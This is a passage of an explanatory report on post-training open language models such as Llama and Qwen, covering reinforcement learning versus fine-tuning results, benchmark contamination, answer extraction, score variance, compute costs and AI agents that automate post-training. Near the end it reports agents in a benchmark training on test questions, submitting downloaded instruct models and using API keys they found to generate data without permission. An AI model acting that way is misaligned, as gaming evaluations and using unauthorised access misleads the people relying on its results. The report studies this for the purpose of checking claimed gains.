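Wang and colleagues then applied reinforcement learning to the 1B and 3B models. The 3B version trained on long solutions performed about as well as Qwen 2.5 3B given the same reinforcement learning, so Llama's weak response was not a fixed property of its design. Scores before reinforcement learning did not fully predict this response. In an earlier trial, versions of Llama with 70 and 100 billion tokens of extra training scored about the same at first, but the 100-billion-token version did better after reinforcement learning.

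The experiment doesn't show that general mathematical text alone would have closed the gap. Many of the long solutions in the last stage were distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and some of the question sets were derived from the same sources as the tests. Wang and colleagues list training without such distillation as future work.

Llama is not hard to train with reinforcement learning in general. In the instruction-following experiments by Pyatkin and colleagues, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B did as well as Qwen 2.5 7B. The difference between the two model families shows up mainly in mathematics, which Qwen's developers had concentrated on.

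### Random rewards

If reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve problems, it should require a reward that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Spurious Rewards* by replacing the verifier with progressively worse substitutes. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of Qwen specialised in mathematics, with GRPO for 300 steps. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before this training.

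| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing: half of all responses, chosen at random | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Random rewards gave almost three quarters of the gain from rewards for correct answers, but this result did not hold for Llama. Across four Llama 3.1 and 3.2 models, random rewards and rewards for wrong answers mostly left scores unchanged or lowered them. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct improved only when the rewards carried real information about the answers.

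Random rewards favour no response over another on average, so it is surprising that they have any consistent effect. Shao and colleagues trace the effect to clipping in GRPO. Once a token has become, for example, 20% more likely in one round, rewards that would raise its probability further are ignored, while those that would lower it still count. But a token with a probability of 0.9 never reaches this limit, because a 20% increase would take its probability above 1. Over many rounds, the model shifts towards whatever it already tended to write. When the team turned clipping off, the reliable gain disappeared and results varied by chance from run to run.

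Qwen2.5-Math-7B already tended to write Python code as part of its reasoning. It did so in 65% of its responses, though it couldn't run the code and had to predict the output itself. It was right in 61% of those responses and only about 28% of the others. Training with random rewards raised the share of responses with code above 90%. Most of the improvement may have been possible without training, because making each response begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised the score by 15 points. The same opening lowered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%, because Llama had no such skill to bring out.

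Researchers disagree about whether Qwen was reasoning or recalling memorized answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that the training makes Qwen recall answers to test questions it saw in pretraining. Some of the original results fit this explanation. Random rewards raised the AIME 2024 score by 10.2 points, but none of the substitutes added more than 4.5 on AIME 2025, which contains questions written after Qwen's training data was collected. But each test has only 30 questions, so one question is worth 3.3 points. Shao and colleagues also found that Qwen stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar questions, which counts against the memory explanation. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, 2026) also argues that random rewards can help on tests the model has not seen.

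Part of the gain may also reflect a low starting score. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is so sensitive to prompt wording that adding irrelevant placeholder text could raise its score before training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that researchers should credit training with better reasoning only if the trained model beats the original model prompted with worked examples.

These results mean that a gain on Qwen is weak evidence for a new training method. Shao and colleagues tested two published methods that had worked on Qwen and found that they often did nothing for Llama. Correct rewards still seem to teach Qwen something more, since with them its use of code rose at first and then declined as its reasoning in ordinary language became more accurate.

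How much pretraining a model has had also affects how much it improves with reinforcement learning. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports applying reinforcement learning to copies of OLMo 2, an Allen Institute model, saved at different points in its training. Early copies barely improved even with correct rewards. Later ones improved with correct rewards, and some of the last ones reached high accuracy with random rewards.

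### Controlled experiments in 2026

Researchers can't inspect the pretraining data of Llama or Qwen, so they can only guess which abilities came from it. Some of the 2026 experiments avoid this problem by controlling the data the model is trained on.

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters from scratch on human chess games. The models produced only chess moves. The team then used SFT on examples that explored possible lines of play, followed by GRPO on puzzles.

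Reinforcement learning steadily raised the share of puzzles the models solved on the first try. For all but the smallest model in that comparison, pass@16 hardly changed, which agrees with the findings of Yue and colleagues. Better pretraining led to better results after reinforcement learning, and models trained on more games also improved faster. The team found a similar relationship when they trained a 1B language model on mathematics.

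In chess, the researchers could also calculate the probability of every legal move before and after training. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already favoured. On hard ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three. But it also strengthened wrong moves more often on hard puzzles, so the gains and losses partly cancelled out in pass@16.

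Ma and Anand chose a task that their models could not do at all. The model sees three pairs of coloured grids and must write a short program, in a specialised language, that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. A two-operation program might rotate the grid and then recolour it. The researchers excluded any program that a shorter one could replace, such as flipping a grid left to right and then top to bottom, which is the same as a single half-turn.

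Researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 450 one-operation programs and 100 two-operation programs. The model then solved 18.3% of new two-operation tasks within 64 tries, and 33.6% when trained with 250 two-operation examples. When the two-operation examples contained shortcuts, it solved at most 1%. Supervised fine-tuning therefore added a new ability with a few hundred well-chosen examples, which is hard to reconcile with a strict form of the superficial alignment hypothesis.

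Reinforcement learning added much less. When the model had seen only one-operation programs, it never learned to combine two operations through GRPO. It produced no correct program in 512 tries at each of 500 tasks, so there was nothing to reward. When SFT had included two-operation programs, GRPO raised the score at 64 tries by about two points, but this advantage was gone by 512 tries.

The result carried over to the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. After SFT with 250 two-operation examples, it solved 22.65% of the tasks within 64 tries, and GRPO raised this to 25.4%. Neither model family improved detectably on tasks that needed three or four operations. In most of these experiments the models answered without writing out their reasoning, so they had little chance to explore. Starting with SFT on examples with synthetic reasoning made no difference, but the team did not test free reasoning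 with backtracking.

If a model needs some form of a skill before reinforcement learning can improve it, researchers must first teach it any skill it lacks. Gandhi and colleagues used a stronger model for this. *SkillFactory* (ICLR 2026) describes rearranging the model's own attempts into examples of checking or retrying. For instance, a failed attempt followed by a successful one can serve as an example of trying again. Models trained on these examples scored lower at first, but after reinforcement learning they did better on harder versions of the task. They also lost less ability on unrelated tasks than models that went straight to reinforcement learning. Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored Primitive Initialization is the Secret Key to Reinforcement Learning*, instead automate the search for useful reasoning patterns to teach by SFT, and report better results in mathematics and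 logic.

### Definitions and facts in dispute

Some of this disagreement is about words. Shen and colleagues call it "tail discovery" when a correct move rises from below 5% into the top three. But a move with a 4% chance will turn up at least once in 16 tries 48% of the time, so by the pass@k standard the model could already find it. Both descriptions fit the same measurements, and no experiment can settle how rarely a model can succeed and still count as having an ability.

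The term "post-training" also causes confusion, because it covers very different methods and amounts of data. LIMA's hypothesis is plausible for a thousand examples of good chat responses, but much less so for the 800,000 reasoning examples that DeepSeek used. OctoThinker's training on 220 billion tokens is closer to a second round of pretraining. People who say that post-training adds nothing new are often thinking of small datasets or short reinforcement learning runs, while those who disagree may be thinking of distillation.

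*ProRL* reports that much longer reinforcement learning can keep raising pass@k at high k. Yue and colleagues studied shorter runs and left open whether larger ones would overtake the base model. Shao and colleagues likewise limit their claim to the amount of compute that open projects use.

Experiments conflict on whether reinforcement learning can combine known skills into new ones. The type of task may explain why. Ma and Anand note that the positive results came from tasks whose skills were probably already in the models' pretraining data, whereas their own grid language was new to the model. They also cite work suggesting that reinforcement learning adds abilities only when pretraining has left room for improvement and the training problems are hard but not out of reach.

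Outsiders may not be able to determine why Qwen has an advantage over Llama in mathematics. Better reasoning habits, practice with code and memorised test questions could all contribute, and the experiments show that the first two matter for at least some Qwen models. Measuring how much each contributes would require the unreleased pretraining data.

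## How to tell whether a capability was gained

The debate over whether training adds abilities relies on benchmark scores, but a score can rise even if the model has learned nothing useful. The model may have trained on some of the test questions, or it may have started putting its answers where the grading program can find them. Scores also vary by chance, and a team that compares many versions of a model will tend to publish a lucky one. Researchers have measured these effects, and some are larger than the gains papers report.

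### Test questions in the training data

Test questions often get into training data by accident, because many public datasets are compiled from older ones. Lambert and colleagues searched Tülu 3's candidate prompts for eight-token sequences that also appeared in test questions. They counted a prompt as overlapping with a question if the shared sequences covered more than half of the question's tokens, and a dataset as contaminated if it overlapped with more than 2% of the questions in any test.

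When a contaminated dataset was too useful to drop, the team removed only the matching prompts. NuminaMath-TIR, a public mathematics collection, lost the 11.3% of its examples that overlapped with MATH. Several rounds of cleaning lowered the average score slightly. Contamination may have been inflating the score, but the model also lost some practice material. The method can find a copied problem with different numbers, but it will usually miss a reworded one.

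Even a training set that contains no test questions can closely resemble the test. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that reinforcement learning on a benchmark's training questions raised scores almost as much as training on its test questions. The resulting models still struggled when the type or difficulty of the problems changed. This matters for Tülu 3, whose RLVR stage used the training questions of GSM8K and MATH.

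Cleaning the post-training data also doesn't remove contamination from the base model's pretraining data. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tested for such contamination without access to the pretraining data. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the problem exactly in 54.6% of cases and gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the incomplete problems. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. Neither model completed any problem exactly on LiveMathBench, a newer test.

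This is strong evidence that Qwen's training text included much of MATH-500. Wu and colleagues also argue that this overlap explains why random rewards raised Qwen's scores. When they trained the same model on newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards helped steadily. That experiment is less conclusive because long calculations with random numbers differ from competition problems in other ways besides being new.

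### Finding the answer in the response

An answer extractor is the part of a grading program that finds the final answer in a response. Tülu 3 models often ignored the answer format shown in the MATH prompt, so the team wrote an extractor that tries three formats. Accepting three formats instead of one raised some MATH scores by up to 10 points, more than RLVR added at any model size.

*Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) measured how much of a reported gain can come only from how answers are extracted. On one multiple-choice question, the base version of Qwen2.5-7B ended with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." After reinforcement learning on mathematics, the model gave the same answer but put B in a box, using a typesetting command common in mathematics. An extractor that recognises only boxed answers marks the base model wrong.

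The trained model gained 30.6 points with that extractor on 500 questions from ARC-Challenge, a school science test. The same responses showed a gain of 9.8 points with Lyu's own extractor, which accepts an answer in the box or in the text, and 1.0 point with an extractor from Qwen's published code.

With Lyu's extractor, the average gain across four 7B models and three tests outside mathematics fell from 22.5 points to 4.0, so 82% of the gain was a change of format. The share was 77% when language models read a sample of the responses instead. For a 32B model trained with a different recipe, it was only about 2%, partly because the base model already boxed its answers when prompted to. Lyu wrote the prompts for these tests, so the 82% does not apply directly to any published result.

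An extractor that accepts more formats can still miss answers. In a trial with Llama 3.1 8B, training moved the answers to places that Lyu's extractor did not check, and the score measured with it fell by 19 points.

Formatting also affects comparisons between developers. Lambert and colleagues write in their abstract that Tülu 3 surpasses the instruct versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, but in their table Qwen 2.5 7B has a higher average than Tülu 3 8B, 66.5 to 65.1. The claim holds for the larger models, where Tülu 3 70B averages 76.2 and Qwen 2.5 72B 72.8. However, the 72B Qwen scored only 34.2 on DROP, a reading test on which the 7B Qwen scored 54.4.

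The team notes that many of the lowest scores came from models failing to follow the format of the worked examples in the prompt, or from repetitive output. This probably happened to Qwen on DROP. If it had matched Tülu's 74.3 there, its average would have been 76.1, almost level with Tülu's. Prompts with worked examples were still common in the summer of 2024, but by early 2025 developers had mostly stopped using them to test post-trained models, according to RLHF Book's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*.

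### Chance

Training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, which the software derives from a number called the seed. Tülu 3 ran SFT on the 70B model with three seeds and got average scores of 70.0, 71.8 and 72.6. The scores from five runs of the 8B model were much closer together, from 59.8 to 60.1. Tülu 3 kept the best run at each size. The 2.6-point spread among the 70B runs is larger than the final Tülu 3 70B's 2.1-point lead over Llama 3.1 70B Instruct.

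Testing adds more randomness when the model picks its tokens partly by chance. If it has probability p of answering each of n questions correctly, the standard deviation of its score is:

√(p(1 − p) / n)

If a model has a 0.3 chance of answering each question correctly, the standard deviation of its score is 8.4 points on AIME, which has 30 questions, and 2.0 points on MATH-500, which has 500. Averaging ten runs reduces the AIME figure to 2.6. Real scores vary somewhat less, because a model gets some questions right almost every time and others almost never.

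Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine small reasoning models 20 times each and found that scores on AIME 2024 varied by up to 15 points. Running the same model on different computer clusters changed its score by up to 8 points, even after they averaged over several seeds. They recommend at least ten runs for tests this small.

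### Choosing the best version

During RLVR, the Tülu 3 team tested the 8B model every 100 steps, released the version that did best on MATH and IFEval, and reported its scores on those same tests. If ten versions were equally good and chance moved each score independently, with a standard deviation of one point, the best of the ten would score about 1.5 points above the average. Versions from a single training run are not independent, so picking the best one inflates the score by less, but the team also used these tests to choose datasets, algorithms and settings.

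To check how much this mattered, they split their tests into a development suite, which guided their decisions, and an unseen suite, which they did not look at until they had finished. They also dropped every training dataset contaminated with the unseen tests. For each skill, the table compares a development test with an unseen one, using the 8B model after SFT and after all training.

| Skill | Development test | After SFT | Final | Unseen test | After SFT | Final |
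|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | MMLU | 65.9 | 68.2 | GPQA | 31.9 | 35.7 |
| Reasoning | BigBenchHard | 67.9 | 66.0 | AGIEval | 56.2 | 59.3 |
| Mathematics | MATH | 31.5 | 43.7 | DeepMind Mathematics | 32.3 | 35.4 |
| Programming | HumanEval | 86.2 | 83.9 | BigCodeBench | 11.5 | 7.4 |
| Precise instructions | IFEval | 72.8 | 82.4 | IFEval-OOD | 17.6 | 24.3 |
| Average | | 64.9 | 68.8 | | 29.9 | 32.4 |

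The average score improved on both suites, but the mathematics score rose 12.2 points on MATH and only 3.1 on the unseen test. For the 70B model, the gains were 9.3 and 0.1 points. Lambert and colleagues think the main reason is format. MATH often requires answers in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and the models kept using it on the unseen test, where it disrupted their reasoning and the extraction of answers. The unseen test score is therefore a poor measure of their mathematical ability, but a user who wanted plain answers would have the same problem.

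IFEval-OOD uses 52 types of constraint that are not in IFEval, and the final 8B model scored far lower on it and on IFBench than on IFEval. After SFT, the persona examples had added 19 points to the model's IFEval score but barely changed its IFEval-OOD score, which was 17.6 with them and 18.0 without. The mathematics examples added 9 points on the unseen mathematics test, about as much as on MATH. The model therefore seems to have learned mathematics from the SFT data that carried over to other problems, but from the persona examples it seems to have learned mostly how to meet IFEval's own constraints.

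The unseen suite also reversed the comparison with Meta's model. Tülu 3 beat Llama 3.1 Instruct by about two points on the development suite at both 8B and 70B, but Llama led on the unseen suite by 36.4 to 34.2 at 8B and 51.3 to 47.2 at 70B. Only the development suite tests safety, which was one of Tülu's strengths, but Tülu would still have led there by more than a point without it. Nobody outside Meta knows whether its developers used any of the unseen suite's tests while building Llama, so some of them may have been unseen only for Tülu.

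### Audits of reasoning gains

After DeepSeek-R1 came out in January 2025, many groups reported that reinforcement learning had improved small reasoning models. Hochlehnert and colleagues retested some of these models under the same conditions, with ten runs for each AIME score. All the models they retested were built on Qwen, not Llama.

| Model | Further training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
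|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | None | 28.7 | 22.3 | 84.9 |
| Open-RS3 | Reinforcement learning | 29.7 | 24.7 | 84.2 |
| DeepScaleR | Reinforcement learning | 37.0 | 30.3 | 87.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | None | 20.7 | 8.7 | 64.3 |
| Oat-Zero | Reinforcement learning | 28.0 | 8.8 | 79.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | None | 12.3 | 7.3 | 77.1 |
| OpenThinker | SFT | 30.5 | 26.0 | 88.3 |

The retest found no significant improvement in the Open-RS models, whose developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests. Of the models made by applying reinforcement learning to R1-Distill 1.5B, only DeepScaleR showed clear gains across tests. Reinforcement learning on base models did help. Oat-Zero, for example, gained 15 points on MATH-500, but it gained 7.3 points on AIME 2024 and almost nothing on AIME 2025. Hochlehnert and colleagues take such differences as a sign of overfitting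 to the older test. Each AIME test has only 30 questions, so the pattern across several models is better evidence of overfitting than any one model's results. SFT produced the most consistent gains, though it had the advantage of examples from much stronger models.

Chandak and colleagues examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning and found a simpler problem. Most of the papers reported a score for the original model that was well below its official score or the one from the standardised retest. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than the properly tested original. Better prompts, suitable sampling settings and a more reliable answer extractor could have produced the same improvement without training.

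### The Llama 4 scores

Even an accurate score is misleading if it was measured on a different model from the one people can download. Chatbot Arena, also called LMArena, is a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. When Meta launched Llama 4 in April 2025, its announcement, which Willison reproduces, advertised a rating of 1417 on the site for an "experimental chat version" of Maverick. The downloadable weights were for a different version.

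Meta had put "Experimental" in the name of its entry, and LMArena did not specifically forbid customised models, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. But Meta did not say that the rating didn't apply to the downloadable model. LMArena wrote in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to appeal to voters. The site changed its policy and added the released version, which ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the "results were fudged a little bit", as Williams recounts.

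Meta had also tested many more versions than it disclosed. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) identified 27 private Meta models on the site in the month before the release. If 27 models were equally good, the best would score about two standard deviations above the average by chance.

Taking part in LMArena also gives a company data to train on. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% increased its win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, from 23.5% to 49.9%. The researchers disclose that many of them work for Cohere, which submits its own models to the site. Because Maverick's weights were public, LMArena could test the released model itself, which outsiders often can't do when a company keeps its weights private.

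### A checklist for claims about fine-tuned models

- Did the score come from the same weights that people can download?
- Did the developers test the original model with the same prompt, length limit and extractor, and does its score match other published results?
- How often did the extractor find an answer in the original model's responses? If it often found none, part of the gain may be a change of format.
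- How many questions does the test have, and how many times did the developers run it? A five-point gain from one run of a 30-question test means very little.
- How many versions did the developers compare, and did they choose between them using the tests they report?
- How did they search the training data for test questions, and does the gain appear on a test written after the base model's training data was collected?
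- Does the skill carry over to a test whose format or constraints the training examples did not copy?
- If the experiment used only Qwen, has anyone repeated it on Llama or another family?

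## Cost, hardware, licences and skills

Testing a model properly takes extra runs, which add to the cost of the final training runs. At 2026 prices, a group could rent the hardware to repeat the whole Tülu 3 recipe on the 8B model for about $3,000. Developing the recipe cost the Allen Institute far more, and costs rise quickly with model size.

### Tülu 3's final runs

Lambert and colleagues trained the 8B model with SFT for 6 hours on 32 H100s, or 192 H100-hours. The table gives H100-hours for the other stages, calculated the same way. The figures marked "about" are estimates that assume SFT and DPO take 5.8 times as many H100-hours for the 405B model as for the 70B, in proportion to the number of weights.

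| | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 192 | 3,200 | about 18,500 |
| DPO | 80 | 1,216 | about 7,000 |
| Reward model | 72 | – | – |
| RLVR | 520 | 2,880 | 11,776 |
| Total H100-hours | 864 | 7,296 | about 37,300 |
| Price at $3.39 an hour | $2,900 | $24,700 | $126,000 |
| Price at $5.97 an hour | $5,200 | $43,600 | $223,000 |
| Meta's own training, H100-hours | 1.46 million | 7.0 million | 30.84 million |

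The larger models reused the 8B reward model, so it appears only once. Meta's hours come from the Llama 3.1 model card.

The lower price is a market median cited in *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026), a guide from a company that rents out H100s. The higher price is what Amazon charged in October for H100s booked in advance, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), which its publisher keeps up to date. Prices had risen during the year, and SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported a 40% increase in H100 rents as demand for AI models grew. The higher price is probably more realistic for the 70B and 405B models, because they need many processors joined by a fast network, while the cheapest offers tend to be for single processors.

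Even the 405B total is only about 1/800 of Meta's total for the same model. At the lower price, Meta's hours would cost about $4.9 million for the 8B model and $105 million for the 405B.

RLVR took 60% of the hours for the 8B model and raised its average score by 0.4 points, while DPO took 80 hours and raised it by about four. A group with little money could stop after DPO and lose little, unless it cared mainly about mathematics or following precise instructions. The released models needed slightly fewer RLVR hours than the team used, because it let each run continue past the version it published.

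Continued pretraining usually costs more than this. At $3.39 per H100-hour, training ProLong to handle longer documents would cost about $49,000 (14,400 hours), and training Swallow 70B in Japanese would cost about $98,000 (roughly 29,000 hours).

### Failed runs, data and people

The Tülu 3 team ran SFT on the 70B model with three seeds and kept the best run. If the other two took as long as the published run, together they used 6,400 H100-hours, nearly as much as the whole final recipe for that model. For RLVR, the team did twelve runs to compare two ways of starting the value model, each with six strengths of the KL penalty. Even if each run was only half as long as the final 8B run, the twelve would have taken about 3,100 H100-hours, more than three times the 8B total in the table.

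Some methods used computing time but contributed nothing to the published models. In online DPO, the model being trained writes two responses to a prompt, a reward model picks the better one, and DPO trains on the pair. Lambert and colleagues tried this on mathematics problems for 200,000 attempts, but GSM8K scores hardly improved and MATH scores fell. They also tried rejection sampling, in which a judge chooses the best responses for the next round of training. The gains were too small to justify the computing time, partly because publicly available judges often could not identify the best response.

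The team also paid for closed models to write and rate data. For most of the 271,409 preference pairs in the 8B mix, GPT-4o rated four responses on four qualities, for a total of roughly four million ratings. The team chose GPT-4o partly for its low price per request.

Staff were probably the largest cost. The paper has 23 authors, and the final 70B runs would cost about $1,075 per author at the lower price, much less than a month's pay for a researcher in Seattle. The institute also had help with computing. Lambert and colleagues thank Microsoft Azure and the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource pilot, an American programme that gives researchers computing time, and used Google's TPU chips through another research programme.

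Ai2 could not afford to search for good settings at the largest model size, so it followed a rule of thumb from earlier Llama projects that larger models need lower learning rates. With 256 processors running at once, hardware failed more often, and the team had to restart training fairly frequently. At $3.39 per processor per hour, an idle hour for a cluster this size costs $868.

### From one graphics card to a cluster

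The cheapest way to train a Llama model is on a gaming computer. A card with 24 GB of memory can hold the 8B model in four-bit form, with room for a LoRA adapter and the activations of fairly short examples. This is enough for SFT on a few thousand examples, and the only running cost is electricity. QLoRA reports training an adapter for the 65B version of the first Llama in about a day on a single 48 GB professional card. Reinforcement learning is harder to fit on a small card.

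A rented machine with eight H100s has 640 GB of memory, enough to train all the weights of an 8B model. The machine costs about $27 an hour at the median price or $48 from Amazon. Running the full Tülu 3 recipe on it would take four and a half days. The instruction-following experiments by Pyatkin and colleagues took about a day each on eight GPUs, and would cost around $650 each if the GPUs were H100s. The same machine can train an adapter for the 70B model, but it can't train all of that model's weights in the standard way, which needs about 1,120 GB.

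Hosted services let people train models without managing hardware. The best known is Tinker, from Thinking Machines, the company behind the LoRA experiments described earlier. It launched as a service for training LoRA adapters. The customer writes the training loop and chooses the data and the loss, while Tinker runs the calculations on its own processors. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Tinker opened to everyone in December 2025 and had added Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model. Sacra's *Tinker becomes metered model infrastructure* lists Llama 3 among Tinker's other models and notes that customers can download what they have trained.

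Tinker charges by the token, with separate prices for reading prompts, generating responses and training. Huynh (2026), in *Tinker Model Pricing*, gives a training price for Qwen3-8B of $0.44 per million tokens from 17 July 2026, up from $0.40. Three passes over 1,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each would cost:

1,000 × 1,000 × 3 = 3 million tokens, and 3 × $0.44 = $1.32

No one could rent and set up a machine for so little. For large jobs the costs are closer. Two passes over the 4.3 billion tokens of reasoning that DeepSeek used for its distilled models would cost about $3,800 on Tinker. Rented H100s running at the speed of ProLong's first stage would do it in about 950 hours, for $3,200. Huynh estimates that for small models, Tinker costs two to four times as much as renting processors. Beam, which published the estimate, sells computing itself, but the figure is plausible because ProLong's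 very long sequences slowed its training and so raised the rental cost calculated here. Tinker customers also pay for every response the model generates during reinforcement learning.

Training all the weights of the larger models requires a cluster. The Tülu 3 team used 64 H100 GPUs for SFT and DPO on the 70B model and 256 for the 405B. Few university groups have that many GPUs to themselves, although some can apply for time on a national supercomputer.

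### Why very large releases are harder to retrain

Muse Spark Open, Meta's 816-billion-parameter model from October 2026, is easy to obtain and surprisingly easy to run. Meta reports that it fits on two Apple Mac Studios with 512 GB of memory each. At the usual 16 bits per weight it would need 1,632 GB, so the weights must be in a more compact form. Training all of them in the standard way takes far more memory:

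816 billion weights × 16 bytes = 13,056 GB, or at least 164 H100s

This leaves out the activations. Storing the optimiser's averages in eight bits would reduce the minimum to 102 H100s, which still means thirteen eight-GPU machines. Computation is less of an obstacle. Each token passes through only 42 billion weights, so training takes less computation per token than it does for Llama 3.1 70B. But the cluster has to hold every weight and move data quickly between machines.

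Developers who have the hardware can use TorchTitan, a free program for training large models. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) announces that TorchTitan supports both SFT and reinforcement learning on Muse Spark Open. Smaller groups could train an adapter instead. The frozen weights would take 408 GB in four-bit form, which leaves some room for training on a single machine with eight H100s, so many outside developers can adapt the model even though few can retrain it fully.

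Besides memory, another difficulty is that Meta built the model for long programming tasks. In a Microsoft training run described in Lambert's (2026) talk *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, the median attempt took 7 minutes for mathematics and science and 93 minutes for software engineering. The programming attempts typically involved 249 exchanges with the software environment. GRPO needs several attempts at each problem, and each programming attempt needs its own copy of the software.

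In a talk, Lambert, the first author of the Tülu 3 paper, concludes that complete post-training at the frontier is "rapidly becoming less accessible due to resource requirements". The talk also includes an estimate of how Anthropic and OpenAI divide their computing, in which pretraining falls from 67% to 7% between early 2024 and late 2026, while post-training and reinforcement learning rise from 5% to 55%. Recipes have also become more complicated, as several developers now train a separate specialist model for each field and then distil them into one, so a single release requires many full training runs.

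Tülu 3 cost little relative to pretraining, which is typical of 2024 methods applied to 2024 models. Those methods still work and are cheaper than ever to use, but they no longer reproduce what the leading companies do. Lambert thinks enough funding and commitment could close that gap.

### AI agents that do post-training

Post-training also takes skill in finding data, writing the training program, noticing when something has gone wrong and deciding what to try next. AI agents, which are language models that can run programs and search the web by themselves, now do much of this work when the model being trained is small.

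In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave each agent a base model, a target test, one H100, internet access and ten hours, but no training data or starter code. The 28 tasks paired each of four base models with each of seven tests. The models came from the Qwen, SmolLM and Gemma families and had 1.7 to 4 billion parameters. The rules forbade training on test questions or substituting another model. When an AI judge found a violation, the agent received the base model's score.

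In one task, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve Gemma 3 4B at HumanEval's programming problems. The agent found a public dataset, wrote a program to train an adapter and filtered out examples that resembled the test. Its first run, on 203,178 examples, was 38% complete when it timed out after nearly six hours. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples and started again. When the trained model would not load, the agent found that a configuration file was missing and downloaded it. The final model solved 37.3% of the problems in the agent's own check, up from zero. The agent's use of Claude cost $4.62, and the H100 would have cost about $28 at $3 an hour.

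The best agent in March, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2% across all the tasks, compared with 7.5% for the base models and 51.1% for the developers' own instruct versions. The average gives more weight to tests on which instruct versions improve least over base models. But the base models scored 18.1% without training when Rank and colleagues put a few worked examples in the prompt. A good part of the agents' gain may therefore have come from teaching the models to answer in the right format.

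AI agents sometimes beat a model's developers on a narrow target. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma 3 4B specifically for BFCL, a test of calling software functions correctly, and raised its score to 89%. Google's instruct version, which was trained for many uses, scored 67%.

Agents have improved quickly since then. *TrainExplorer* (2026), from November, gives results for newer ones on Qwen3 4B:

| Test | Base model | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Official instruct version |
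|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL | 0.0 | 47.0 | 93.5 | 84.0 |
| GSM8K | 21.1 | 51.5 | 75.0 | 82.2 |
| HumanEval | 6.1 | 29.0 | 56.1 | 70.1 |
| GPQA | 4.9 | 27.7 | 30.5 | 33.3 |
| HealthBench | 0.0 | 32.6 | 27.5 | 29.6 |
| ArenaHard, creative writing | 0.4 | 37.2 | 13.6 | 49.2 |
| AIME 2025 | – | 16.7 | 15.0 | 26.7 |
| Weighted average | 4.5 | 30.8 | 36.5 | 44.8 |

GPT-5.6 Sol closed 79% of the gap between the base model and the official model. In March, the best agent had closed 36%, though that figure covers four base models rather than one. The agents are still weakest at creative writing and competition mathematics.

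Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) tried to make the agents more systematic in *LLM Agents for Automated Post-Training via Structured Recipe Optimization*. Their agent first lists its options for data sources, data processing, proportions and training settings. It then proposes several combinations, and a statistical model fitted to the earlier results picks the one most likely to bring an improvement. After each run, any new dataset the agent has generated becomes another option.

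On HumanEval, Qwen3 1.7B scored 52.4% with this method's first recipe. Rewriting the training examples raised the score to 55.5%, and adding examples based on the model's mistakes on other problems raised it to 62.2%. GRPO and some changes to the settings raised it to 64.6%, compared with 68.9% for the official instruct version.

Liu and colleagues also gave agents 20 hours on one GPU to improve a model on six tests at once, which is closer to what the Tülu 3 team did. With their method and DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the agent, Qwen3 4B averaged 53.8, compared with 40.8 for the best earlier method and 69.5 for the official version of the model. When the agent designed its recipes freely instead of choosing from a list, the average fell to 40.3. The advantage over other methods was smaller on Qwen3 1.7B with the same agent, where their method scored 45.3 and a rival called AutoTrainess scored 45.1.

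These scores are probably somewhat too high, because the agents could score their models on the target tests as they worked and keep the best version. In the Gemma example, the agent checked its model on 150 of HumanEval's 164 problems. Rank and colleagues also caught agents training on test questions, submitting instruct models they had downloaded, and generating data without permission using API keys they had found. Anyone who hands post-training to an agent therefore needs a way to check where the improvement came from.

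These experiments each used no more than one GPU and models of at most 4 billion parameters, none of them Llama. They show that an agent can do much of the routine skilled work in a small project. They give little evidence that an agent could keep 256 processors running or balance a dozen skills in one model. That may change soon, since developers have begun to train agents specifically for post-training. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes a system that produces post-training tasks in bulk, so that a model can learn from its attempts at them.

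### What the licences allow

Anyone who post-trains a Llama model needs permission to use and share the result. Meta's custom licence lets people use, modify and redistribute the models for free, including commercially, but imposes conditions that ordinary open-source licences do not have.

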